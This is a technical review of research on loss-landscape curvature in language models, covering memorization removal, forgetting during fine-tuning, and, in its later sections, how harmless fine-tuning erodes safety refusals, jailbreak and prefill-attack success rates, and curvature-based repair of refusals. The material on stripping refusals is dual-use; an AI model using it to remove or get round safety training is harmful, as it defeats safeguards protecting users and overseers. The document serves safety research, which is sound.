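Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, deleted the flattest parts of several weight matrices in OLMo-2 7B. They measured curvature with K-FAC, which builds its approximation from two smaller matrices per layer. Pairing an eigenvector of one with an eigenvector of the other gives a component of the weight matrix, and the product of the two eigenvalues is that component's curvature. The edit works as follows:

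1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model to compute the two smaller matrices.
2. Rewrite the weight matrix as a sum of components.
3. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total.
4. Set all the other components to zero.

If one small matrix has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and the other has 5 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1. The first accounts for 76% of the total, so the edit keeps it and deletes the other three.

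The researchers edited two matrices in each of three late layers of the 32-layer model. They tested recitation by giving the model 64 tokens of a passage it had memorized in pretraining and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on this and other kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example (score before and after) |
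|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Pretraining passages, 99.9 and 3.4 |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems, 67.5 and 44.7 |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% | TriviaQA, 78.0 and 64.8 |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the relevant article, 76.0 and 72.0 |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions, 76.4 and 81.2 |

The mathematical errors were often in calculation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a separate test of multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2 to 11.6.

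In these layers, logical reasoning depends mostly on the sharper components, while recitation depends on the flat ones. Arithmetic and factual recall fall in between. Merullo and colleagues can only speculate about why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorized individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other inputs use.

It is less clear that curvature is the best way to find these components. Deleting the directions with the smallest singular values, which requires no curvature measurement, cut exact recitation of pretraining passages to 3.0%. Recitation of famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune either edit, fell from 99.9% to 17.5% with this simpler method and to 16.1% with K-FAC. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-weight version of the model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit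 and 39.6% after the simpler one. The two methods may select many of the same directions, but the researchers did not test this directly.

### Flat on average, vital to a few inputs

These results seem to contradict earlier research that linked memorization to sharp curvature. That research measured the loss on one memorized example at a time, where a small change in the weights can ruin an exact recitation, whereas K-FAC averages curvature over many texts. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that a direction is flat on average if moving along it changes the loss on very few examples.

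Suppose that one direction affects the loss on only one input in 10,000, where the curvature is 1,000. A second direction affects the loss on every input equally, with curvature 1. The average curvatures are 0.1 and 1, so the first direction looks ten times flatter. Moving the weights by 0.1 along it raises the average loss by only 0.0005, but raises the loss on the rare input by 5, enough to destroy whatever the model had learned about it. The same move along the second direction raises the loss on every input by 0.005, a negligible amount.

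Factual recall followed this pattern. For common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, the edit changed accuracy by a few percentage points at most. For the rarest kinds, such as the chief executive of a company, accuracy fell by 78% of its original value. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of only 0.18.

Average pretraining loss can therefore rise only slightly even when a model has completely lost a rare ability. Protecting the directions that are sharp on general text might not protect that ability, because whether a direction counts as sharp depends on the mix of inputs. If a tenth of the inputs in the example used the first direction, its average curvature would be 100 instead of 0.1. To protect a rare behaviour using curvature, a developer would need to measure curvature on enough inputs that call for that behaviour.

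### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. With its Fisher-weighted penalty, the loss on a new task becomes

L_new(θ) + ½λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θ* is the old weights, Fᵢ their diagonal Fisher entries and λ the strength of the penalty. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out the Bayesian reasoning behind it. The old data make some values of the weights more probable than others, and these probabilities serve as the starting point for learning the new task. EWC approximates their logarithm by a quadratic centred on θ*, with the Fisher matrix as its curvature.

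In a small example, two weights start at zero and have Fisher entries of 200 and 0.5. The new task's loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)², so it only requires the weights to add up to 1.

| Training | θ₁ (sharp) | θ₂ (flat) | New loss | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 25.1 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.002 | 0.666 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.950 | 0.001 | 0.23 |

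Without a penalty, gradient descent moves both weights equally. EWC shifts nearly all the movement to the flat weight, so the network learns the new task with little damage to the old one. An equal penalty on both weights would still move them equally, so it could reduce the damage only by holding back learning on the new task. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) compared the two kinds of penalty and found that weighting by the Fisher matrix worked significantly better. Weighting by the running average of squared gradients, which Adam already keeps, takes even less computation and also beat the unweighted penalty.

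EWC works this well only if the diagonal describes the curvature adequately. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) measured the similarity between an old task's full Fisher matrix and its diagonal, on a scale where 1 means they are proportional. The similarity was about 0.09, compared with 0.01 for a matrix that treats all weights alike. The diagonal therefore accounts for less than 1% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and the rest comes from entries that describe interactions between weights. EWC still reduced forgetting compared with ordinary training, and using the full matrix reduced it further, as the curvature account predicts.

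Watts and colleagues used EWC to fine-tune language models pretrained with either SAM or AdamW. The models pretrained with SAM had a strictly better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Flattening the loss during pretraining therefore gave a benefit that EWC's penalty on weight changes during fine-tuning did not provide.

### Keeping updates in flat directions

A projection method prevents movement in sharp directions instead of penalising it. If u is a sharp direction of length 1 and g is the new task's gradient, the method subtracts (u·g)u from g, which leaves only the part of g perpendicular to u. It does the same for every direction it protects.

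Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, applied this to model editing, which changes specific facts in a trained model. They estimated curvature with K-FAC on samples of Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct while removing the sharp components of each gradient. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 edits from each of three datasets. The general score is the average of five benchmarks (knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness, science and mathematics). It was 64.2 before editing.

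| Dataset | Edits learned, ordinary (%) | Edits learned, projected (%) | General score, ordinary | General score, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 46.8 | 80.5 | 51.2 | 63.8 |
| CounterFact | 12.3 | 79.4 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| WikiBigEdit | 23.3 | 77.0 | 53.9 | 64.1 |

Projection nearly eliminated the loss of general ability. It also made the edits more successful, even though it restricts learning, because the model had to write its answers freely and ordinary fine-tuning had damaged its fluency and its ability to follow instructions. The edits were less reliable when the researchers asked questions without the question-answering context used in the table. On WikiBigEdit, for example, the success rate with projection dropped to 28.4%.

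A sequential version of the method can also protect earlier edits. After each batch, it adds the curvature of the new facts to its running estimate, so later batches avoid the directions those facts depend on. On ZsRE, it got 71.1% of the edits right, compared with 3.6% for ordinary fine-tuning in batches.

These experiments change the direction of the update, so they are stronger evidence than a correlation. However, removing part of each gradient can also shorten the update, and the comparison doesn't include projection onto a random set of directions of the same size. Preserving general abilities also doesn't require using curvature. On ZsRE, fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer kept the general score at 64.1 and got 69.5% of the edits right. Using curvature seems to let a model learn more for the same loss of general ability, and the single-layer method did much worse with 10,000 edits.

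A smaller experiment gives better evidence that curvature itself is useful. Ikram and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, then on clothing, and tried projections based on different matrices. The true Hessian gave the best tradeoff between the two tasks. K-FAC came reasonably close, and a projection based only on the layers' inputs did worse.

CrispEdit confines changes to flat directions and preserves mathematical ability, yet deleting flat components from OLMo-2 7B damaged that ability. Deletion removes everything the model has stored in those directions, including whatever arithmetic relies on. Adding a few thousand facts with CrispEdit also changes the weights along flat directions, but there are so many of these directions that untargeted changes may leave most of what arithmetic relies on intact. The models and edited layers also differ, so this explanation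 would need to be tested by making both edits on one model.

Adam can partly undo a projection because it rescales each weight's step after the gradient is projected. Suppose the sharp direction is (1, 1). A projected gradient of (1, −1) has no component along it. If Adam divides the first entry by 1 and the second by 0.1, the step becomes (1, −10), and 40% of its squared length lies along the sharp direction. The method in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) therefore constrains both the gradient and Adam's final step. Removing either constraint lowered scores by 9 to 15 points in the paper's tests.

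Measuring curvature in a large model takes a lot of computation, so some methods protect the main singular directions of the weight matrices instead. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) limits how much fine-tuning rotates these directions. The simple singular-value edit worked in OLMo-2 7B, which suggests that singular directions may be a workable substitute for measured curvature.

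### An early test of sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used SAM during fine-tuning in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, before Watts and colleagues used it in pretraining. They first compared three versions of Llama 2-7B. One had trained only on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and the other two had trained on Alpaca and then on a second dataset. The version that forgot most also had the sharpest loss surface. But while its general knowledge score fell from 40.5 to 23.3, its measured curvature rose by less than 2%, from 52.9 to 53.8. This is weak evidence that sharpness caused the forgetting, because the comparison covered only three models and measured curvature along two random directions after the forgetting had happened.

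The results with SAM were more striking. The table shows average scores on tests of knowledge, understanding, reasoning and exam questions.

| Model and second dataset | After Alpaca | Second dataset, AdamW | Second dataset, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, ShareGPT | 51.9 | 45.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2-7B, Open-Platypus | 51.9 | 45.2 | 52.2 |
| Llama 2-7B, MetaMathQA | 51.9 | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| Llama 2-13B, Open-Platypus | 61.5 | 52.2 | 62.0 |
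| TinyLlama-1.1B, Open-Platypus | 31.7 | 31.9 | 31.6 |

TinyLlama did not forget under ordinary training, so there was no forgetting for SAM to reduce. The SAM runs made one pass through the data and the AdamW runs made two, to offset the extra gradients SAM computes. The shorter training doesn't explain the difference between their results, since Llama 2-7B scored 45.1 in the Open-Platypus comparison after one pass with AdamW.

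SAM may still have reduced forgetting partly because the weights changed more slowly. Li and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved or how flat the SAM models were. They checked learning with HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, where SAM and AdamW scored about the same, but these benchmarks test common sense and truthfulness rather than the training material. SAM also flattened the loss on the new data, whereas the forgetting formula depends on the curvature of the loss on the old data. The experiment shows that SAM can reduce forgetting during fine-tuning, but not that lower curvature along the update was the reason.

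### Flattening a model without changing its function

The rescaling objection to sharpness is that a model's sharpness can change while its outputs stay the same. *Learning-Forgetting Optimality in Supervised Finetuning*, a 2026 study, uses this fact in a method called Scale Invariant Balancing (SIB). Before fine-tuning, SIB rescales the weights to flatten the loss without changing the function the model computes. The rescaled model therefore starts with the same knowledge and scores as the original, which is not true of models pretrained with SAM.

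The effect of SIB depended on how the original model behaved. In some cases, learning and forgetting rose together gradually, and SIB improved the tradeoff. In others, the study found a "cliff", where some training recipes caused no forgetting but changing the recipe caused catastrophic forgetting without any further learning. Established methods for preventing forgetting made little difference in these cases. A companion paper, *SIB*, instead describes the second group as models that ordinary fine-tuning already leaves intact, so SIB has little to improve.

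Where SIB helps, the benefit must come from how the optimizer's steps interact with the new scale of the weights, not from better knowledge in the starting model. For example, in the earlier two-weight network, adding 0.01 to both weights does about 25 times as much damage at (10, 0.1) as at the balanced point (1, 1).

But adjusting the step size for each weight can give the same benefit without changing the sharpness. At (10, 0.1), a step of 0.1 on the first weight and 0.001 on the second increases each by 1%. The loss then rises by 0.0002, the same as at the balanced point. If Adam uses a suitable learning rate for each weight, training the original model can follow the same path as training the rescaled one, apart from weight decay and small numerical terms. So sharpness matters when the optimizer's step sizes do not adjust to it.

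Some of SAM's benefit may come from balancing the sizes of different sets of weights. *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* shows that when a model multiplies two sets of weights together, as LoRA does, SAM tends to make them similar in size. A method that directly encourages this balance improved test performance on three families of language model and avoided 95% of SAM's extra computation. Those tests measured performance on the new task, so it is still unknown whether balance also explains SAM's effect on forgetting.

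The cliff is harder to reconcile with a quadratic formula, because damage grows smoothly with distance when the curvature is constant along a fixed direction. An abrupt change suggests that the weights have entered a region where the loss landscape is different, or that the training recipe has changed the direction of the update. Measuring the curvature at the starting point would not predict either.

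### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old data into the new training data. It needs no estimate of curvature, but it is closely related to EWC. If the gradient of the old loss was zero at the start, it is approximately HΔ once the weights have moved by Δ. This is also the gradient of ½ΔᵀHΔ, the penalty that EWC approximates with a diagonal matrix. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument and predicts that a larger store of old examples can substitute for a stronger EWC penalty. Unlike EWC, replay computes the old loss at the current weights, so it includes interactions between weights and remains accurate when the quadratic approximation fails.

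In practice, replay has been very effective. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined replay of a substitute for the original pretraining data with a KL penalty during LoRA fine-tuning. With a weak penalty, the models learned as much as under standard fine-tuning but forgot less than a seventh as much. A penalty ten times stronger prevented almost all forgetting but slightly reduced learning.

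Replay doesn't require the old data, because a model can generate its own replay text. Marek and colleagues generated this text with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by giving it only the marker that begins a document. Their KL penalty was important, because ordinary next-token training on text from a public dataset increased forgetting. They suggest this happened because the model then had another new dataset to learn. In their smaller models, replay also allowed fast fine-tuning at a high learning rate without the usual damage.

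Replay does not always work better than SAM. In the Llama 2-7B experiment with Open-Platypus, Li and colleagues measured an average score of 48.1 with replay alone, 52.2 with SAM alone and 51.1 with both. Replay's success depends on which old data a developer replays, and how much. *Replay on Demand* (2026) found that more replay reduced forgetting but also limited learning. Its method replays more of the kinds of knowledge that a model would otherwise forget most. For the same amount of learning from legal texts, loss on old data rose by 0.071 with this method and by 0.125 with a fixed 10% share of replay. Such a method can protect a rare ability that has little influence on average curvature, if the replay data include examples of it.

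Both replay and curvature-based protection also require the model to have room for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models on English, each with six million weights, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. The model trained on less text could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was near its capacity, and a stronger penalty helped it keep more English only by making it learn less Spanish.

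## Is refusal behaviour held in a sharp or a flat part of the landscape?

Researchers have described refusal in two ways that seem to conflict. Some describe it as depending on a few very sharp directions. Springer and colleagues base their theory of safety loss on this assumption, and cite an experiment in which deleting 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their importance to safety, destroyed its refusals. Others report that safety training flattens the loss landscape, and that refusals survive large random changes to the weights.

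Refusal behaviour can be held in a part of the landscape that is sharp in one sense and flat in another, because "sharp" can mean sharper than other directions or sharper than at another stage of training. Suppose the safety loss has curvatures of 100, 50 and 50 in three directions before safety training, and 1, 0.1 and 0.1 afterwards. Every direction is now at least 100 times flatter, but the sharpest direction's share of the total curvature has risen from 50% to 83%.

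### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models along random directions and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. The models were versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna with 7 or 8 billion weights. The researchers scaled the change to each layer by the size of its weights, so a distance of 0.5 meant a change half that size. In all four models, refusals stayed about as reliable as before up to a certain distance, beyond which the attack success rate rose almost in a single step. They called the region within that distance the safety basin.

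The VISAGE score summarises the basin as the average of 100 minus the attack success rate over random distances of up to 0.5 in either direction. Before any change, the four models looked about equally safe, complying with between 0.2% and 2.5% of harmful requests. But their VISAGE scores differed, with Llama 3 highest, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Models with higher scores also stayed safer after fine-tuning, although a comparison of so few models is weak evidence.

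How researchers score a badly damaged model can change the apparent width of the basin. Peng and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense would have counted as compliance. They checked for this and found that the models still wrote fluently where the attack success rate was high. Chen and colleagues' scoring may instead make a damaged model look safe. They estimate with 99% confidence that Qwen2.5-7B keeps its full safety score along more than 90% of random directions when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, but the same model scored zero on their coding test at 0.006. Some of its safety at 0.01 may come from an inability to give a useful answer to anything.

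The landscape can also form a basin along random directions and still have a few very sharp directions, such as the worst-case one that Chen and colleagues found, because random updates barely move the weights along them.

Peng and colleagues found that slight random changes to the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna affected refusals of plain harmful requests much less than they affected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with such requests. The changes substantially lowered the success of jailbreaks that earlier researchers had created for these models.

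### Directions in which the basin is narrow

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in the weight space of Llama-2-7B. The alignment direction runs from the base model's weights to the chat model's, and the harmful direction is the update from fine-tuning on harmful examples. The chat model stayed safe when its weights were moved a long way along the alignment direction, but quickly became unsafe when they were moved along the harmful one. The paper therefore describes the basin, the region of weights where the model stays safe, as narrow.

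They go further and treat all movement perpendicular to the alignment direction as potentially harmful. But Peng and colleagues found that models can move a long way along random directions without losing safety, and random directions are also almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, so only some perpendicular directions are dangerous.

The angles that Yang and colleagues measured don't settle the question. The cosine similarity between the harmful and alignment directions averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and they take the lower value as a sign that safety training has given the landscape a special structure. But two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of √(2/πn), which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. A value of 0.0085 would be typical of only about 9,000 dimensions, so it is unclear what the random baseline represents.

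The AsFT method penalises the squared length of the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Llama 2 with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The penalty reduced the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0%, and accuracy on the new task was 84.3% with or without it. With no harmful examples in the data, ordinary fine-tuning gave 2.4% unsafe answers and the penalty gave 1.6%, so there was little damage to prevent. If the method treats the alignment direction as a single vector, it penalises nearly all movement. Comparing it with an equal penalty on every direction would show whether the alignment direction itself matters.

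### No separate safety subspace

If a few directions controlled refusal and nothing else, a developer could protect them without limiting what the model learns. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they found the main singular directions of the change made by safety or general alignment training. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, harmful answers or a mixture, and tested the effect of keeping only the part of the update in those directions.

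The main directions contained no larger a share of the harmful updates than of the useful ones. Moving along them affected both harmful and useful behaviour more than moving along random directions did. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen model after training on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Accuracy on GSM8K | Harmfulness |
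|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Half of the dimensions, chosen at random | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Half of the dimensions, the main alignment directions | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

Removing the main directions instead lowered both accuracy and harmfulness, so it didn't selectively remove the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. In the models with general alignment training, the main directions of the useful and harmful updates overlapped with each other more than either did with those of the alignment update.

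They studied the directions in which training had moved the weights, which may not be the directions where the safety loss curves most, so their results don't rule out a few sharp safety directions. The results do suggest that directions with a strong effect on refusal also matter for other abilities. If so, protecting those directions would make the model worse at learning new tasks.

### Sharpness before and after harmless fine-tuning

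Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two accounts in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They propose that refusal depends on a few directions, that safety training makes the landscape flatter, and that harmless fine-tuning makes it sharp again in the last layers.

Guo and colleagues gave the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training, on either 256 examples or about 10,000. GPT-4o wrote refusals to harmful requests for the larger set. After this training, the models complied with no requests in HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, for only 25 steps. The attack success rate of the models with the most safety training rose from zero to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen.

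To measure sharpness, they computed an empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix and took its largest eigenvalue. They used 100 harmful requests with refusals as the answers, and 100 science questions from a dataset called SciQ with the correct answers. Their results fall into three stages of training:

- **Before the extra safety training.** The top direction held 0.491 of the measured curvature on safety data and 0.271 on SciQ, where the total covers the 64 largest eigenvalues of each matrix.
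- **After the extra safety training.** Safety sharpness was about 100 times lower in most layers.
- **After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.** Safety sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose in the last ones. In the final layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the result of the layer's main calculation back into the model's running state, it rose 11.2 times. In a separate model trained on SciQ, science sharpness in the same matrix rose 1.2 times.

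The difference in concentration may partly reflect how similar the answers are to each other. Refusals tend to start with similar words, so their gradients should point in similar directions, which puts more of the empirical Fisher into a single eigenvalue. Answers to science questions vary more. The estimated number of important directions differed only modestly, at 8 for safety and 11 for SciQ. Guo and colleagues also measured concentration before the extra safety training, so their figures don't show that this training concentrated refusal in fewer directions.

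### Fit or geometry?

The hundredfold fall in sharpness is hard to interpret because the empirical Fisher shrinks when a model fits the answers well. Guo and colleagues took the 100 harmful requests from the safety training set, so the model had already trained on these refusals.

The effect of fit can be large in the earlier model, whose only weight is its log-odds of refusing. Suppose safety training raises the probability of refusal from 0.5 to 0.95, and fine-tuning then lowers it to 0.833.

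| Stage | Probability of refusing | Empirical Fisher | True curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After safety training | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.833 | 0.028 | 0.139 |

In this one-weight model, the empirical Fisher falls by a factor of 100 and then rises by a factor of 11.2, the same changes that Guo and colleagues measured. The true curvature falls by a factor of about five and then rises by a factor of about three. The model can't show how much of the measured change came from fit, but in it, modest changes in confidence are enough to produce changes that large.

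*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) defends the empirical Fisher on the grounds that it behaves much like the true Fisher when a model is confident in the right answers. Both approach zero as that confidence grows, but in the one-weight model the empirical Fisher is 19 times smaller than the true one when the right answer has a probability of 0.95. Van de Ven notes that the empirical version is still common in research on forgetting.

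When a model fits the data poorly, the empirical Fisher can also register slope as curvature. Kunstner and colleagues show that this matrix is the covariance of the examples' gradients plus the average gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The largest eigenvalue of the empirical Fisher is therefore at least the squared length of the average gradient. When fine-tuning makes refusals less likely, the loss on them becomes steeper, which can raise the measured sharpness even if the curvature has not changed.

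However, a worse fit to refusals doesn't easily explain the difference between layers. It produces larger errors at every layer, which should tend to raise the empirical Fisher throughout the network. In the experiment, the Fisher kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the last ones. This difference is better evidence of a geometric change than the size of either figure. The contrast with SciQ is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning may have worsened the model's fit to refusals more than its fit to science answers.

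Guo and colleagues could separate the model's fit to the data from the curvature of the loss by computing the true Fisher instead. They would also need to test harmful requests from outside the training set and measure the loss on refusals at each stage.

Even if the last layers did become sharper, the forgetting formula wouldn't explain why the model lost its refusals. In that formula, the damage depends on curvature at the starting weights, where measured safety sharpness was low. Guo and colleagues found the high value at the end, after the damage. That sharpness could still make the model more fragile under further training.

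The level of sharpness also doesn't match the level of safety. If the extra safety training made the last layer 100 times flatter, as it did most of the others, the 11.2-fold rise in sharpness during fine-tuning would still leave it about nine times flatter than before that training. Yet the attack success rate was 6.2% before the extra safety training and 59.6% after fine-tuning.

### What the last layer controls

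Guo and colleagues also examined how the fine-tuned Llama model processes harmful requests. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into scores for possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. They then calculated a refusal margin, which is the highest score for a token that begins a refusal minus the highest score for one that begins a compliant answer. In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

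They then copied internal states from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, a technique called activation patching. Replacing the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original refusal margin. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

This result is weak evidence of where fine-tuning did its damage. Only a normalization step and the output matrix come between the final layer and the next-token scores. If fine-tuning had left those two unchanged, copying the final state would have restored exactly 100% of the margin, even if all the damage had happened in the first layer. Patches at earlier layers are more informative, since the fine-tuned model's later layers still process the copied state. These patches had less effect, which suggests that later processing matters.

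Refusal also returns easily after fine-tuning, which the paper takes as further evidence that fine-tuning overrides refusal without erasing it. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting Llama's answers with "I'm sorry", without any further training, lowered its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained on 256 safety examples.

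Fast recovery could also mean that refusing is easy to learn. Giving the same ten examples to a model with no safety training would test this. A model that refused everything would also have an attack success rate of zero, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often the recovered models refused harmless requests. Scores on their tests of general ability mostly changed little after recovery, but scores on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, fell by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen in the versions with the most safety training and full fine-tuning.

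### Which harmless examples do the damage?

Some earlier work attributed the loss of refusals to a minority of unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflict least, as ranked by each of two published methods. With the first method, the attack success rate was 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With the second, it was 62% to 71%, and for the model with the most safety training it was higher than with random examples. Avoiding conflicting examples can therefore reduce the loss of refusals but doesn't prevent it.

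Whether safety is unusually fragile depends on the model. In the versions with the most safety training, Qwen's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, fell from 73.7 to 68.7 after 100 examples, a small drop next to its loss of refusals. Llama's score fell from 63.1 to 47.2. Guessing gives about 25, so Llama lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing.

### LoRA and sharpness-aware training

Guo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimization that scales the uphill step for each weight by that weight's size. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

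| Model and extra safety training | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 | ASAM, 100 | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 63.3 | 71.2 | 44.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 58.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 31.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 32.7 | 57.9 | 9.1 | 60.3 |
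| Qwen, 256 examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 69.4 | 21.2 | 52.1 |
| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 24.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 | 34.2 |

LoRA protected refusals better than ASAM in every comparison. At 100 examples, ASAM helped Qwen considerably but Llama much less, and both methods mostly became less effective with more data. Full fine-tuning did most of its damage within the first 100 examples. Using 5,000 examples lowered the attack success rate slightly in five of the six cases but severely damaged general ability. The Llama model with the most safety training fell to 27.6 on MMLU, close to guessing, compared with 63.2 when trained with LoRA.

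Guo and colleagues attribute the protection to lower sharpness in the last layers. But they don't report how sharp the models trained with LoRA or ASAM were, or how far their weights moved. LoRA also preserved MMLU scores, so it may have changed the model less in every respect.

### The shape of the loss on harmful content

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning suppresses safety without erasing it. They computed the loss of three chat models on each HEx-PHI example before and after fine-tuning on Dolly, another instruction dataset. The correlations between the losses before and after were 0.85 to 0.995, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 on code, medical questions and reading comprehension.

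Bach and colleagues also compared the curvature of Llama 3's loss before and after fine-tuning. They moved the weights over a 20 × 20 grid spanned by two gradient-based directions and estimated the sum of the curvatures along those directions at each point. The curvature patterns before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.985 for harmful content and 0.80 for general instructions, which they express as structural differences of 1.46% and 20.37%. With LoRA, the differences were 12.8% and 72.0%.

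Correlation ignores scale, so a landscape that became ten times sharper everywhere would still have a structural difference of zero. The result is compatible with the large changes in sharpness that Guo and colleagues measured. A high correlation doesn't mean a model is still safe. With LoRA, the losses of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.995, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

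It is also unclear how this loss relates to refusal. Bach and colleagues describe HEx-PHI as a set of harmful instructions but don't specify which answers, if any, the loss covers. The average loss for Llama 2 was 11.35 before fine-tuning. If that is an average per token, it is worse than the loss of 10.4 from guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens. The stable shape may belong to text to which the models assign extremely low probability both before and after fine-tuning.

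### A repair method that uses curvature

Bach and colleagues developed a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning. It tries to raise the loss on harmful content without raising the loss on the new task by more than 0.1. Its update points along

H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful content and H is the Hessian of the loss on the new task. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks movement in directions that are sharp for the new task and enlarges it in flat ones.

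Suppose the gradient of the harmful loss, g, is 1 in each of two directions, and the task loss has curvatures of 200 and 0.5 in those directions. If H is the Hessian of the task loss, then H⁻¹g is (0.005, 2). An update of one tenth of H⁻¹g raises the harmful loss by about 0.2 and the task loss by 0.01. An update along g that raises the harmful loss by the same amount would raise the task loss by about 1.0, or 100 times as much.

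The method approximates H⁻¹ with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from how the gradient changes over a series of small steps. Ten steps are enough, and the whole repair takes 18.5 minutes on one GPU for a model with seven billion weights. In practice, the estimate also includes curvature from harmful examples, and Bach and colleagues used 256 for the curvature and another 50 for the gradient. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to 382 requests from AdvBench. SaLoRA, another method, adds a fixed safety module during fine-tuning.

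| Model and fine-tuning method | After fine-tuning | After repair | With SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 25.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 24.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2-7B, LoRA | 21.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 42.0 | 10.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2-7B, full | 52.0 | 22.5 | not reported |

The repair also widened the safety basin. Qwen's VISAGE score was 56.1 after repair, compared with 21.1 after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The repair was less effective against an attack that starts the model's answer with words other than a refusal. That attack succeeded 63.0% of the time on the repaired Llama 3.1, compared with 78.4% on the fine-tuned version and 47.4% on the original.

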